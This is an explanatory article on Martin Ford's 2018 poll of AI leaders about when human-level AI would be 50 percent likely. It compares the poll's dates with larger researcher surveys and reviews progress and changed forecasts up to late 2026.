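# Martin Ford's 2018 poll of AI leaders on when human-level AI will arrive

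## What did Ford ask, and what dates did he get?

In 2018 the futurist Martin Ford asked 23 prominent figures in artificial intelligence (AI) to guess the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50 percent likely to exist. Eighteen of them named a year. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google, gave the earliest, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The other sixteen answered anonymously. The average of the eighteen answers is 2099. Ford printed the results in a two-page chapter at the end of *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018), a book of interviews with the same 23 people. In that chapter he called the poll a "very informal survey".

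Ford is a writer, not an AI researcher. He has degrees in computer engineering and business, founded a software company in Silicon Valley, and became known for *Rise of the Robots* (2015), which argued that automating routine work would widen inequality and might cause unemployment. He still writes on that theme, most recently in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (In These Times, August 2026). Ben Renow-Clarke, an editor at Packt, proposed the interview book in late 2017. Ford asked everyone he interviewed about jobs and the economy, the dangers of AI, and the path to human-level AI. He asked for a date as part of the last topic.

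### What Ford meant by human-level AI

Ford asked about what is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. A Go program or a system for reading X-rays, by contrast, can do only one task. Ford used "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably. In his glossary, he describes AGI as "a true thinking machine" and gives examples from film and television, including HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Mr. Data from *Star Trek*. He adds that all of them could pass the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. Ford published no stricter definition with his poll.

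That let people answer about different things, and the two who answered publicly probably did. Kurzweil considers the Turing test a good measure of human-level intelligence if it lasts hours rather than minutes, and he has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that an AI will pass one by 2029. Brooks told Ford that a machine equivalent to a human would need "full awareness", including a memory of its own experience and a grasp of long-term goals. A program could satisfy the judges of Kapor's bet and still fall well short of Brooks's standard. Some of the gap between 2029 and 2200 may therefore come from different definitions of human-level AI rather than different expectations about the speed of progress.

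### What a 50 percent date means

A 50 percent date is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The same forecaster will usually see a real chance that AGI arrives well before that year and a real chance that it won't arrive until long after. For example, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026 put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033.

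The spread can be far wider when the date is far away. Three of Ford's interviewees said 2068, which was 50 years away. Suppose one of them thought that AGI, if it had not yet arrived, had the same chance of arriving each year. A 50 percent chance by 2068 then means about 1.4 percent a year, with a 24 percent chance by 2038 and a 25 percent chance of still having no AGI in 2118. Another might have been nearly certain that it would come in the 2060s and still have given Ford the same year. Ford says that many people mentioned intervals during the interviews, but his list gives one year per person and doesn't show how sure anyone was.

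Anyone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive cannot name a date by which it has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and Ford's list has no row for "never".

Journalists did not always report the probability behind the dates. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) opened with Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 and Brooks's for 2200 without giving a percentage for either. The Verge (2018) did report the 50 percent, but it described AGI as "a comfortable distance away" based on the average date of 2099. That description was the reporter's own and doesn't follow from the average, because an even chance by 2099 is compatible with a sizeable chance by 2050.

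### The people and the conversations

Ford chose the 23 himself. He conceded that the choice was subjective, but he was confident that almost anyone who knew the field well would choose many of the same people. He sorted most of them by their attitude to deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI advances of the 2010s. In deep learning, software with many layers of simple artificial "neurons" learns from large numbers of examples. The list below roughly follows Ford's sorting and gives the affiliations his publisher listed at the time.

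- Deep learning researchers: Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto and Google), Yann LeCun (Facebook), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Andrew Ng (AI Fund), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford and Google), Jeff Dean (Google) and Demis Hassabis (DeepMind).
- Researchers who thought deep learning would need help from other methods: Barbara Grosz (Harvard), David Ferrucci (Elemental Cognition), Gary Marcus (New York University), Josh Tenenbaum (MIT), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley), Daphne Koller (Stanford) and Judea Pearl (UCLA).
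- Roboticists: Rodney Brooks (Rethink Robotics), Daniela Rus (MIT) and Cynthia Breazeal (MIT).
- Others: Ray Kurzweil (Google); Rana el Kaliouby (Affectiva), who builds systems that respond to emotion; Nick Bostrom (Oxford), a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI; James Manyika (McKinsey), who studies automation and work; and Bryan Johnson (Kernel), whose company works on devices to enhance human thinking.

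Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States, two in Canada and two in Britain. None worked in China, although Ford asked several about Chinese competition. Seven had present or past ties to Google or its parent company, Alphabet. Six were women, a share that Ford thought well above the field's average.

Ford held the conversations between February and August 2018. Nearly all lasted at least an hour, and some were much longer. Staff at Packt had the recordings transcribed and edited the text for clarity, and each interviewee could then revise and expand it. The published interviews are therefore good evidence of what these people were willing to endorse, but weaker evidence of exactly how Ford worded his request for a date, which can matter for a forecast.

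### How Ford put the question

Ford published two versions of his question. In the book's introduction, he writes that he asked in what year people thought human-level AI "might be achieved, with a 50 percent probability". In the survey chapter, he writes that he wanted their best guess at a date when there would be "at least a 50 percent probability" that AGI "will have been achieved". Taken literally, the second version has no single answer, because someone who sees a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2068 sees a higher chance by 2100, so both years qualify. Presumably everyone took it to mean the earliest such year, which would make the two versions equivalent.

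The interviews themselves vary more. Ford asked Brooks whether AGI was achievable and, if so, in what timeframe there was "a 50% chance of achieving it". Brooks said it was and gave 2200 as his 50 percent date, calling it "just a guess".

Ford did not ask Kurzweil that question, at least in the interview as Packt Publishing printed it. He reminded Kurzweil that he had long predicted human-level AI for 2029, and asked, "Is that still the case?" Kurzweil said yes. He explained that in a 1989 book he had given a range of about a decade either side of 2029, and that in 1999 he had settled on 2029 itself. He later repeated that he thought AI would reach a human level by 2029. He does not seem to have been describing even odds. If Kurzweil was 80 or 90 percent sure of 2029, then his 50 percent date was earlier, and the list mixes two kinds of answer.

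Even if Kurzweil's true 50 percent date had been 2019, the average would be only about seven months earlier. The difference matters more when comparing Kurzweil with Brooks, because Kurzweil named a year he expected to be right about, while Brooks named a year he gave a 50 percent chance.

Ford asked Bengio for a timescale and a best guess, without specifying a probability. He may have put the full question to everybody in private, since he must have collected the anonymous dates outside the printed interviews, but readers can't check this from the book.

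### Who refused, and who stayed anonymous

Five people gave no date, despite what Ford calls his "best persuasive efforts". Many of the 23 told him that the path to AGI was highly uncertain, with an unknown number of obstacles. Ford does not name the five, but Bengio seems to be one of them. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that AGI was not going to happen in the next few years.

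Russell may also have declined to give a date. In an interview passage quoted by The Verge, he said that it felt "quite futile" to make a quantitative prediction, because AGI depended on conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. For example, on September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford declared that extracting energy from atoms would never be possible. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, took offence at it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, by Russell's reckoning about 16 hours after Rutherford's declaration. The story is as much a reason to distrust confident late dates as early ones. Either Bengio or Russell could have declined in the interview and then given Ford a number privately, so neither refusal is certain.

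Only two of the eighteen people who answered, Kurzweil and Brooks, let Ford attach their names. Ford told The Verge that those who had picked early years were "probably concerned about being held to it". Because the other answers are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the deep learning researchers gave earlier dates than their critics, or whether people who ran AI companies were more hopeful than professors. Ford, who knows which date belongs to whom, thought there was probably a rough correlation between being young and being optimistic, and he noted that several interviewees were in their 70s and had lived through the field's disappointments. The two public answers don't fit that pattern, since Kurzweil, who gave the earlier date, was 70 when the book came out and Brooks was 63.

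### The eighteen dates

Here is the full set of answers, with a running total that makes the middle of the group easy to find.

| Year given | Years from 2018 | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (Kurzweil) | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 | 8 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 | 9 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 | 11 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 | 14 |
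| 2168 | 150 | 2 | 16 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 | 17 |
| 2200 (Brooks) | 182 | 1 | 18 |

The 18 answers add up to 1,465 years from 2018, an average of 81.4 years, which gives Ford's mean of 2099. The median is six years earlier, at 2093, halfway between the ninth answer, 2088, and the tenth, 2098. A few very late dates cannot move it far. The mean also depends little on the two famous extremes, Kurzweil and Brooks, because they nearly cancel each other out. Without them, the mean of the 16 anonymous answers is about 2097.5.

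An average near the end of the century is a poor description of what people actually said, though. Four of them gave dates within 22 years. Then comes a gap, because nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068, and the remaining fourteen dates are all at least 50 years out. The early four average about 2036 and the other fourteen about 2118, which looks more like two camps than like one group scattered around 2099. (With so few answers, the gap could also be luck.)

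Ford's summary was that the group included several optimists but as a whole saw AGI as at least 50 years away and perhaps 100 or more. The answers fit the first figure better than the second. Fourteen of the eighteen said 50 years or more, and seven said 100 or more. Eleven of the eighteen dates fall before 2100, so a majority expected the chance of AGI to reach 50% within this century. Ford put more weight on the early answers in a later magazine article, *When Will Science Achieve AI*, where he wrote that a number of participants thought AGI might come within 20 years. Three dates on his list are that early (2029, 2036 and 2038), and a fourth, 2040, falls just outside.

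The years also look more precise than they are. Thirteen of the eighteen are a whole number of decades from 2018, and eight of those are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years from it. Three of the other five, 2040, 2080 and 2200, are round calendar years. Only 2029 and 2036 are not round in either sense. Most people seem to have thought in spans such as "fifty years" or "a century", which become 2068 and 2118 when added to 2018. Rounding does not fully account for the gap after 2040, since 30 or 40 years would have been just as round and nobody gave either answer. But it does mean that a ten-year difference between two answers means little, and the median of 2093 is the midpoint of two such answers, one person's 70 years and another's 80.

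## Why was the average later than in larger surveys, and what can 18 guesses show?

In the survey chapter, Ford calls his average of 2099 "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, most of which he says cluster between 2040 and 2050. He suggests that some of those surveys may have included people from outside AI research. In his interview with The Verge, he gave a different reason, the age of the people he had talked to. Neither reason explains much of the gap. Part of it comes from the surveys he chose for comparison, and the rest could easily come from the wording of his question.

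### Which surveys gave 2040 to 2050?

Ford took his range from a list kept by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) covers seven surveys whose median dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI fall between 2035 and 2050, so Ford's summary was roughly right. But all seven date from 2009 to 2013, at least five years before his interviews, and four come from a single study.

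For that study, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 (Ford later interviewed Nick Bostrom). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Among the 170 people who answered, the median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2040. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences devoted to AGI. Another group was the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, 29 of whom replied, with a median of 2050. AI Impacts' table gives 2040 for these 29, but in the paper that is the median for all four groups.

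By 2018, newer surveys had produced later dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used Müller and Bostrom's definition in a survey of AI researchers, roboticists and readers of The Conversation, a news website. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) covers a survey conducted at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, while Ford was still conducting interviews. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) conducted a year later.

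| Survey | Year | Answers | What people had to date | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2012–13 | 170 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 2013 | 29 | The same | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
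| Walsh, AI researchers | 2017 | 200 | Müller and Bostrom's definition | 2061 |
| Walsh, roboticists | 2017 | 101 | The same | 2065 |
| Walsh, news readers | 2017 | 548 | The same | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 | One broadly capable system that does 99 percent of paid human tasks as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Ford | 2018 | 18 | Human-level AI, with no fixed definition | 2093 |
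| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 | Machines that together do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

Most of these dates are medians, but the 2016 figure is a pooled forecast. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and took the year when the average reached 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues combined their answers slightly differently and got nearly the same date with both methods.

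The researcher surveys closest in time to Ford's put the date between 2060 and 2068, 25 to 33 years before his median. That gap is still large, but it is roughly half the one he described.

### Means beside medians

Ford compared the mean of his group's guesses with the medians from other surveys. His group's median was 2093, only six years earlier than its mean, so this mismatch explains little of the gap.

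Ford's average can also be compared with the means from Müller and Bostrom's survey, but a few very late answers could have raised those means considerably. The mean for their most-cited group was 2072, against a median of 2050, and for all respondents it was 2081, against 2040. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000. If 28 of the 29 most-cited researchers had averaged 2050, a single answer of 2688 would have raised the group's mean to 2072.

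The 2018 conference survey shows how misleading a mean can be. For a system that can do 99 percent of human tasks, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a median of 50 years and a mean of 106, even after discarding every answer above 5,000 years. By the means, Ford's leaders expected AGI 25 years earlier than ordinary conference-goers did that summer (2099 against 2124), but by the medians, which are the better guide, they expected it 25 years later (2093 against 2068).

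### Age and eminence

Larger data sets do not support Ford's plausible suggestion, made to The Verge, that people perhaps become "a bit more pessimistic" after working on AI for "decades and decades". AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, effectively zero, between forecasters' ages and how far off they thought human-level AI was, in a collection of public predictions. Researchers who had started their PhDs longer ago gave slightly later dates in the 2016 survey, and those with older first degrees gave slightly earlier ones in the 2019 survey, but neither result was distinguishable from chance. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group was older than the average academic, yet its median was the same as that of a Greek association of AI researchers.

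These surveys included few veterans like Ford's, though. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years. Ford, who knew who gave each date, may well be right about his own group, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that older groups predict later dates.

Leaders may be more cautious than other researchers, whatever their age, although citation counts, a crude measure of eminence, did not predict the dates people gave in 2016 or 2019. The closest thing to a second poll of leaders is a March 2016 survey of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence by Oren Etzioni, whom Ford also interviewed. Etzioni asked when "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 Fellows who replied chose the next 10 years,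 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose "never".

The respondents resembled Ford's group and included some of the same people, since Walsh lists Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks among them. But the poll was about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI, and the answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2200. The poll is therefore consistent with leaders expecting late dates for AGI, but it is only weak evidence that they do.

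Ford's inclusion of roboticists, who might know better than most how hard the physical world is for machines, doesn't help explain the later average either. In Walsh's survey, roboticists' forecasts were only four years later than AI researchers'.

### Outsiders and enthusiasts

Ford also suggested that outsiders made the larger surveys' forecasts earlier, which is partly right. The news readers Walsh surveyed gave a median of 2039, more than 20 years before either group of experts. Walsh noted that Müller and Bostrom's survey, at 2040, was closer to the readers' forecast than to the experts'. He attributed this to the large share of AGI specialists among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who might be expected to think their own project will succeed soon.

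However, outsiders differ widely in their predictions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts public predictions made since 2000 by who made them. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everybody else. So enthusiasm for AGI probably did more than a lack of expertise to make the older surveys' dates earlier. The 2016 survey wasn't tilted toward enthusiasts, as the blog Slate Star Codex noted with approval. Its date was still more than 30 years before Ford's median, so something else must explain much of the difference.

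### Where the researchers studied

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, forecasts did differ widely by where people had taken their undergraduate degrees, a trait Ford did not mention. The pooled forecast of those who had studied in Asia gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while for those who had studied in North America the same chance took 74 years. For the United States alone the figure was 76 years, or 2092 counting from 2016, which is close to Ford's median of 2093.

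Since most of Ford's interviewees worked in the United States, a broad survey with many Asian-educated respondents would naturally give an earlier average than his. The near-perfect match is probably luck, because more than half of his US-based interviewees were born abroad, and it isn't publicly known where the 18 people who gave dates had studied. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference between Asia and North America in 2019, but warned that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they had tested. Even so, the evidence for geography as an explanation is stronger than the evidence for age.

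### How much the wording matters

The 2016 survey also tested the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group when every occupation would be fully automatable, which they defined in nearly the same terms. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the pooled forecasts reached a 50 percent chance after 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations.

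The 77-year gap between those answers is larger than the gap between Ford's average and the surveys he compared it with. It also isn't a side effect of pooling, since it appears in the plain medians that AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives for people who had to name a year for each probability. Those medians were 40 years for tasks and 90 for occupations. Nobody is sure why the answers differ. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the gap again in 2022 and 2023, and noted two differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about what automation would involve.

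The same people also give later dates when the target is stricter. In the 2018 conference survey, the median respondent saw a 50 percent chance that AI systems would be able to do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, 90 percent of those tasks within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50 years.

Ford gave no such threshold. An interviewee who pictured a machine that could do most jobs was answering something like Müller and Bostrom's question, while someone with a standard as strict as Brooks's had good reason to name a later year. Müller and Bostrom also told people to set aside wars and collapses in funding, an instruction that doesn't appear in Ford's published question. Differences like these can easily produce a gap of 25 to 33 years, so wording is the most likely explanation, though we can't check it from the poll.

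The form of Ford's question should have made the dates earlier, because it fixed the probability and asked for the year. The 2016 and 2019 surveys asked some respondents this way and asked others for the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years. Those who named a year consistently expected HLMI sooner. In 2016, for example, their median was a 50 percent chance within 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30 percent. If Ford had asked for probabilities, his group's forecasts might have been even later.

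### Averaging probabilities instead of dates

The 2016 survey's date of 2061 is a pooled forecast, so neither Ford's mean nor his median is quite comparable to it. Pooling his answers would require guessing how likely each person thought human-level AI was by every year other than the one they gave.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 18 saw a constant yearly chance of AGI, just large enough for the cumulative chance to reach 50 percent by the date they gave. None of them told Ford this. For someone whose date was T years after 2018, the probability that AGI arrives within t years of 2018 is then 1 − 2^(−t/T).

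Kurzweil's date of 2029 implies a 53 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, 12 years after the poll. Each answer of 2068 implies 15 percent, and Brooks's 2200 implies 4 percent. The average over all 18 people is about 16 percent, and the four earliest forecasts account for more than half of it. By 2078, the same three dates imply chances of 98, 56 and 20 percent, and the group average reaches 50 percent during that year. By 2099, Ford's "average" date, the group average is 58 percent.

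The pooled date is 21 years earlier than the mean because late answers affect it less. The mean averages the dates themselves, so Brooks's 182 years count more than 16 times as much as Kurzweil's 11. The pooled date comes from averaging probabilities, and Brooks's forecast can delay it only by adding almost nothing to that average in the early years.

If all 18 had instead been certain that AGI would arrive in the year they named, the pooled forecast would reach 50 percent in 2088 and would be only 6 percent in 2030. We can't tell from the poll which assumption is closer to what people believed. The choice moves the 50 percent date by only ten years, but it changes the near-term chance much more, and that chance is the more useful number for anyone deciding how urgently to prepare. On the constant-chance assumption, the forecast from Ford's group is 17 years later than that of the researchers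 surveyed in 2016, while Ford reported a gap of about 50 years.

### What 18 guesses can support

Even with a perfectly worded question, the median of 18 guesses could be far off by chance. If Ford had drawn his 18 people at random from a large population of leading researchers, we could be about 97 percent confident that the population's median was between 2068 and 2118. The 2018 conference survey's date was also 2068. Answers from the five people who refused to guess could have moved the median to either end of that range. If all five had named years before 2068, the median of the 23 would have been 2068, and if all five had named years after 2118, it would have been 2118.

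Ford also picked the participants by hand rather than at random. That is a sensible way to plan a book, but it gives no basis for calculating what the rest of the field thought. The poll therefore shouldn't be cited as the AI field's estimate of when AGI will arrive, whether the figure used is 2099, 2093 or 2078.

Another objection to polling a small elite is that being eminent in AI may not make someone good at forecasting it. *How We're Predicting AI*, an analysis of past predictions, concludes that experts' dates contradict one another badly and look no different from those of non-experts. Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study in which political experts predicted outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

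One argument for Ford's poll is its high response rate. He got dates from 18 of the 23 people he asked, or 78 percent, all of whom had already agreed to talk to him at length. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, thought that Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group was the only sample up to then that consisted of AI scientists, was not dominated by enthusiasts and had an objective rule for selection. Ford's sample had no such rule. But only 29 percent of the most-cited researchers replied, as did 21 percent of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted, so people who find the question silly may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

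Ford also got the leaders' reasons for their guesses. Muehlhauser complained that almost no forecaster explains a date in enough detail for others to see where they disagree. An hour of conversation might draw out that detail, but an online form is unlikely to. Leaders' beliefs also matter in particular because they choose what large laboratories work on.

The poll's firmest result is how much these leaders disagreed. Their guesses were as much as 171 years apart, even though they knew one another's work well and had largely built the field. Most researchers seem not to have realised how wide such disagreement was. In the 2016 survey, more than half of those asked thought that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, but the answers were widely scattered.

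## How do the answers look in December 2026?

None of the eighteen dates has arrived. The earliest, Kurzweil's 2029, is more than two years away, and half of the dates are after 2090.

A 50 percent date is hard to refute, even once it arrives. Suppose AGI arrives in 2029. If we assume the same chance every year, someone who told Ford 2118 would have given AGI by then a probability of about 7 percent, and Brooks, who said 2200, about 4 percent. Such an early arrival would count heavily against the late dates but wouldn't disprove any of them, because unlikely things do happen. Kurzweil's date is easier to refute because he seems to have meant more than even odds, and he will have been wrong if 2029 passes without AGI.

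On the same constant-chance assumption, a 50 percent date of 2029 implies a 40 percent chance of AGI within the eight years since the poll, while 2200 implies 3 percent. If AGI isn't here yet, that is weak evidence against the early dates and almost no evidence against the late ones. Progress on abilities that AI lacked in 2018 is more informative.

### Mathematics

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it for months with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and no version exists that people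 can read. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library verified the proof the day after its release.

AI researchers had not expected this so soon. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, one of which was solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Taken together, the researchers gave only six of the tasks, including this one, less than a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. AI solved one of the problems three years later, though with an expert guiding the work.

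The proof is weaker evidence about whether AI can find its own problems, since Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that coming up with the question or the theory was "much much harder" than solving an existing problem, and that AI might still need "one or two missing ingredients".

### Longer tasks and real work

One of Brooks's requirements for human-level AI was a grasp of long-term goals. Nobody measures that directly, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a related quantity called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives models the same tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,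 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

If that pace held, the time horizon would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028, shortly before Kurzweil's date. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, although one possible bias, that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, remains untested.

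A bigger uncertainty is whether the trend extends to work that a computer cannot grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

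Data from inside AI companies are mixed too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's AI agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

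The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine the forecasts people draw from METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's results are 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. Naam's numbers imply that the companies' own agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

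Naam's critics reply that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have to account for a very large gap. Agents that finish nearly half of their long tasks can still be too unreliable to replace the person who assigns them.

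### Hands and memory

There is much less evidence of progress in the physical world. Wiring a house was another of the six tasks that researchers in 2023 thought unlikely to be feasible within ten years. At a Financial Times summit in London in November 2025, LeCun said that no robot was nearly as smart as a cat, and Fei-Fei Li said that even the most powerful language-based models failed rudimentary tests of spatial intelligence, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Bengio, who was more optimistic about AI in general, agreed that robotics was lagging.

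Brooks made a more specific argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025. Companies were hoping to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. Brooks thought this would fail because human dexterity depends on touch, which a video does not record.

Memory, another of Brooks's requirements, is still a weakness. Benjamin Larsen, who leads AI safety work at the World Economic Forum, said in early 2026 that people still ask of these systems, "why can't you even remember what we talked about five minutes ago". Developers can give a model notes or records of past conversations, but that is different from continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from experience after its training ends. The introduction to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with the researcher about GPT-5.5, calls continual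 learning one of the big unsolved problems in AI.

These gaps matter most to forecasters who had a complete human equivalent in mind. For those who meant a machine that can do office work, the gap in manual skill matters little, but the gap in memory probably still matters.

### Brooks on deep learning

Brooks also predicted in 2018 that deep learning would no longer be the leading method in AI by 2028. That prediction looks likely to fail. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, are a form of deep learning, and LeCun called them "the current dominant paradigm" at the London summit. Bengio objected to calling them language models, because developers now also train them to act as agents that carry out a series of steps. But these agents still rely on deep learning.

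LeCun expects something new to replace language models. But the alternative he described in London, which involves learning the structure of video and other sensor data without human labels, would probably use deep networks too. So even if LeCun is right about language models, Brooks could still be wrong about deep learning.

### Which interviewees have moved?

Among those in the group with a public record, Bengio has changed his outlook most clearly. In his 2018 interview he refused to guess a date. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he shifted his research to the dangers of AI. In London he said that AI would reach roughly the level of an employee within about five years if the growth in its ability to plan over longer periods continued. He stressed that this covered only one category of engineering tasks and that people should remain "really agnostic" about timing. He still declines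 to make a firm forecast, but he now takes an early date seriously.

Hassabis has probably moved as well. In Davos he stood by his estimate of a 50 percent chance, by the end of the decade, of a system with all of humans' cognitive capabilities. The earliest anonymous date in Ford's poll is 2036. Unless Hassabis was one of the five who gave no date, he must have told Ford a year at least six years later than his current one. (He may also have had a broader idea of AGI in mind in 2018, which would account for some of the change.)

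Hinton said in London that a machine that would always win a debate with a person was "definitely" coming within twenty years. That standard is above human level in debating, but it leaves out other human abilities, such as manual skill. His answer fits any of the four earliest dates in the poll, but it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind.

LeCun's answer was the most cautious. He said human-level AI was "not going to be an event", that researchers might make significant progress toward a new paradigm in five to ten years, and that the rest would take longer than people think. (The transcript attributes the remark about a new paradigm to Bengio, but it appears to have swapped the two names in this exchange, since LeCun had been making that argument minutes earlier.) Li seems to have given no date. She is probably the unnamed speaker who said machines already surpass people in some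 ways, such as recognising 22,000 kinds of object, and compared them to airplanes, which fly but not like birds.

Marcus still thinks the field is on the wrong path. According to the notes for an undated episode of the podcast Keen On America, he expects AGI by 2100, but not by 2027 and perhaps not by 2050. He expects it to come probably through a technology nobody has invented yet. In an October 2025 lecture, he argued that the gains from making models larger had begun to fade. METR's measurements since then make it hard to argue that overall progress is slowing, although some of that progress comes from new training methods rather than larger models.

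Kurzweil has not changed his prediction of 2029. He repeated it in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), by which time the date was no longer unusual.

### Newer surveys and forecasts

The large surveys show a bigger shift than these individual statements do. The pooled forecast for HLMI, which Grace and colleagues define as machines that beat human workers at every task, barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered about a year after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. The forecast for the automation of every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still later than Ford's average.

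Respondents in 2023 who named a year, as Ford's interviewees did, put HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. That is 53 years before Ford's median. Those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both forecasts are three years old and predate the recent advances in mathematics and software, so the same researchers would probably give earlier dates today.

Many current forecasts are much earlier, including the Metaculus date of 2033. In Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "very hard" to see how AI that matches Nobel laureates across many fields could take longer than a few years. He expects AI to speed up its own development by writing code and doing research.

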